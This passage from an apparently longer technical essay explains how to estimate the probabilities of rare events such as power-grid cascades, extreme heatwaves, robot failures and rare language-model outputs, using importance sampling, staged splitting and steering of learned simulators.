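Suppose the altered simulator starts a cascade in 10% of the hours instead of 0.1%. Each cascade has a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and each normal hour has a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. A set of 500 rollouts contains about 50 cascades. Their weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 500 gives 0.001, the original probability. The planner calculates 1 − 5,000 × 0.001 and gets −4. The chance that it draws no cascades is now negligible, and the typical error in its estimate of q falls from 141% to 13%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 55,000 rollouts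 to be as precise.

Without the weights, the planner would take the chance of a cascade to be 10% and value an hour near the limit at −499. It would still make the right choice on this grid, but it would be using the wrong probability. If better equipment reduced the true risk to one in 100,000, an hour near the limit would be worth +0.95, which is what the weighted calculation would give. The unweighted calculation would still give −499, because the altered simulator produces as many cascades as before, so the planner would keep avoiding the limit even though running near it would be safe and profitable.

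*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Frank and colleagues considered important events that happen whatever the agent does, and pointed out that ordinary learning is likely to be slow if such events occur only at their natural rate. They assumed a simulator in which the developer can raise the event's probability, and proved that learning from the reweighted data converges. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) added importance sampling to the DESPOT planner, so that rare but critical events are more likely to enter its search tree.

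The weights depend on the model's probabilities. If the model sets q to 0.0001, each cascade gets a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the planner reaches a precise but wrong estimate of +0.5. Importance sampling keeps cascades from being left out of the sample, but it doesn't correct the model's error about how often they happen. Long rollouts add another problem because the weights multiply from step to step. If each of 100 steps is 10% more likely in the altered simulator than in the model, the rollout's weight is about 1/14,000, and a few rollouts with unusually large weights can dominate the average.

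An agent can also gain some of the precision by breaking the event into stages. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for agents, updates the estimate for each state from the estimate for the state that followed, without waiting for the final outcome. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) quantifies the method's advantage over directly averaging the outcomes.

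The grid shows where such an advantage can come from. Suppose that in 1,000 hours near the limit a line fails ten times, and one of those failures becomes a cascade. A direct estimate of q depends on that single cascade and has a typical error of about 100%. Now suppose the records also contain 100 line failures that began at lighter loads but left the grid in the same condition, and that ten of them became cascades. Separately estimating the chance of a line failure and the chance that it spreads, then multiplying them, reduces the typical error to about 43%. The gain depends on assuming that the cause of a failure doesn't affect what follows.

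### A learned model as a guide for a physical one

A learned model that misjudges how often rare events happen can still help find them in a simulator with more accurate frequencies. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) did this for heatwaves in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They trained a fast weather emulator on 100 simulated years, then started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July, aiming for extreme heat in early August. At set times, the emulator forecast each run's outcome. The algorithm copied the most promising runs, stopped others, and tracked how much probability each remaining run represented.

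If half the runs pass a stage, the algorithm can replace each run that passed with two copies, each with half its weight. After ten such stages, all the remaining runs have reached an event with a probability of 1/1,024, even though no single stage was unlikely.

For week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, the method gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of Lancelin and colleagues' reference data. The same number of ordinary runs gave accurate frequencies only for events as rare as about once in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method generally reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 100, although precision for the rarest French heatwaves improved by a factor closer to ten.

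When the researchers drew 50,000 samples directly from the emulator, it gave the wrong frequencies even for events expected about once a decade. In the combined method, the emulator was used only to choose which runs to copy, while PlaSim produced the weather and the weights gave the frequencies, so a poor emulator wastes computing time but doesn't bias the answer. Grid engineers could similarly use a learned model to pick out dangerous faults and a physics-based simulator to work out their effects. The result would be only as realistic as that simulator, and the study didn't test how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones.

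### Steering a video model towards failure

A learned video simulator has no setting for the probability of an accident, so *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers one by changing the random noise from which it generates a video. For a given scene and series of actions, the starting noise determines the whole video. A second AI model checks whether the video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and the method adjusts the noise to make a yes more likely. A penalty keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise produces implausible videos.

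Seo and colleagues tested the method on 100 robot attempts that had failed. With the same computing budget, random sampling generated the failure in 54% of cases and steering in 94%. They then retrained a robot's policy on successful demonstrations, but gave a tenth of the usual weight to any demonstration that failed in a steered video. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

Steering can't make a simulator produce a regime it never learned. A driving model that wasn't trained on collisions did not produce them even when steered. This protects against invented dangers, but it also means that a search may find no failures only because the training data lacked them. The method is also slow, since current video models take several minutes to generate one future.

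A steered failure also doesn't show how likely the failure is. The search finds one starting noise that leads to a spill, but doesn't measure what share of all starting noises would. The penalty doesn't measure the likelihood either, because ordinary-looking noise can lead to a one-in-a-billion outcome. In a test with a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed in 20% of steps, the researchers counted a route as dangerous if any sequence of reversals could cause a crash. A crash that needed ten reversals in a row, about a one-in-ten-million chance, would count as much as one that needed a single reversal.

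Their formula chooses the action with the best worst case. That makes sense when caution loses little, as when a robot can lower an open bag to the table instead of dropping it. On the grid, caution could lose a lot of value. Suppose the chance of a cascade at a moderate load is one in a million, so that an hour at that load is worth +0.995 on average. A planner that considers only the worst plausible future would reject that load, and any other load from which a cascade is possible.

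### From a rare output to a probability

Other methods estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare output. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that outputs too rare to appear in testing can become common once enough people use a model. At a billion replies a day, an output with a probability of one in ten million appears about 100 times a day. Estimating its probability by ordinary sampling would almost certainly give zero.

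Dorman and colleagues' method multiplies the model's probability for each text by e^(−λφ), where φ measures the property of interest and λ sets how strongly to favour it. To sample from the altered distribution, the algorithm repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Preference tuning changes probabilities by the same kind of exponential factor, but Dorman and colleagues keep the weights needed to recover the original probabilities. They tried the method on a small model that writes children's stories, to find out how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They expect that applying it to the largest models will take much more work.

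The best way to estimate a rare event's probability depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often random inputs make a small language model choose a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, which reaches the event in stages as the heatwave study did, generally had less bias. When the score penalized errors in both directions about equally, their method did better than the older one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily,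 the older method could score better.

Although a safety auditor may reasonably prefer the estimate that errs on the high side, a planner that maximises expected value should not. The 5,000 in its calculation already represents the harm, so inflating the probability as well would count the harm twice and sometimes lead the planner to reject a good plan.

All these estimates describe the model, not the world. If a grid model underestimates cascades tenfold, even a perfect estimator will reproduce that error. In their survey of video models, Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating outcome probabilities with observed event rates or a simulator with justifiable assumptions. They also recommend checking that generated failures are physically possible before training on them.

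The grid operator could estimate the probability of a cascade from the pooled logs of similar grids, and the loss from each cascade from steered or physics-based rollouts. If the probability is between 0.0005 and 0.003 and the loss per cascade is between 3,000 and 8,000 units, the expected loss is between 1.5 and 24 units an hour. Even the lowest figure exceeds the gain of 1, so the operator can back off without narrowing the range any further.
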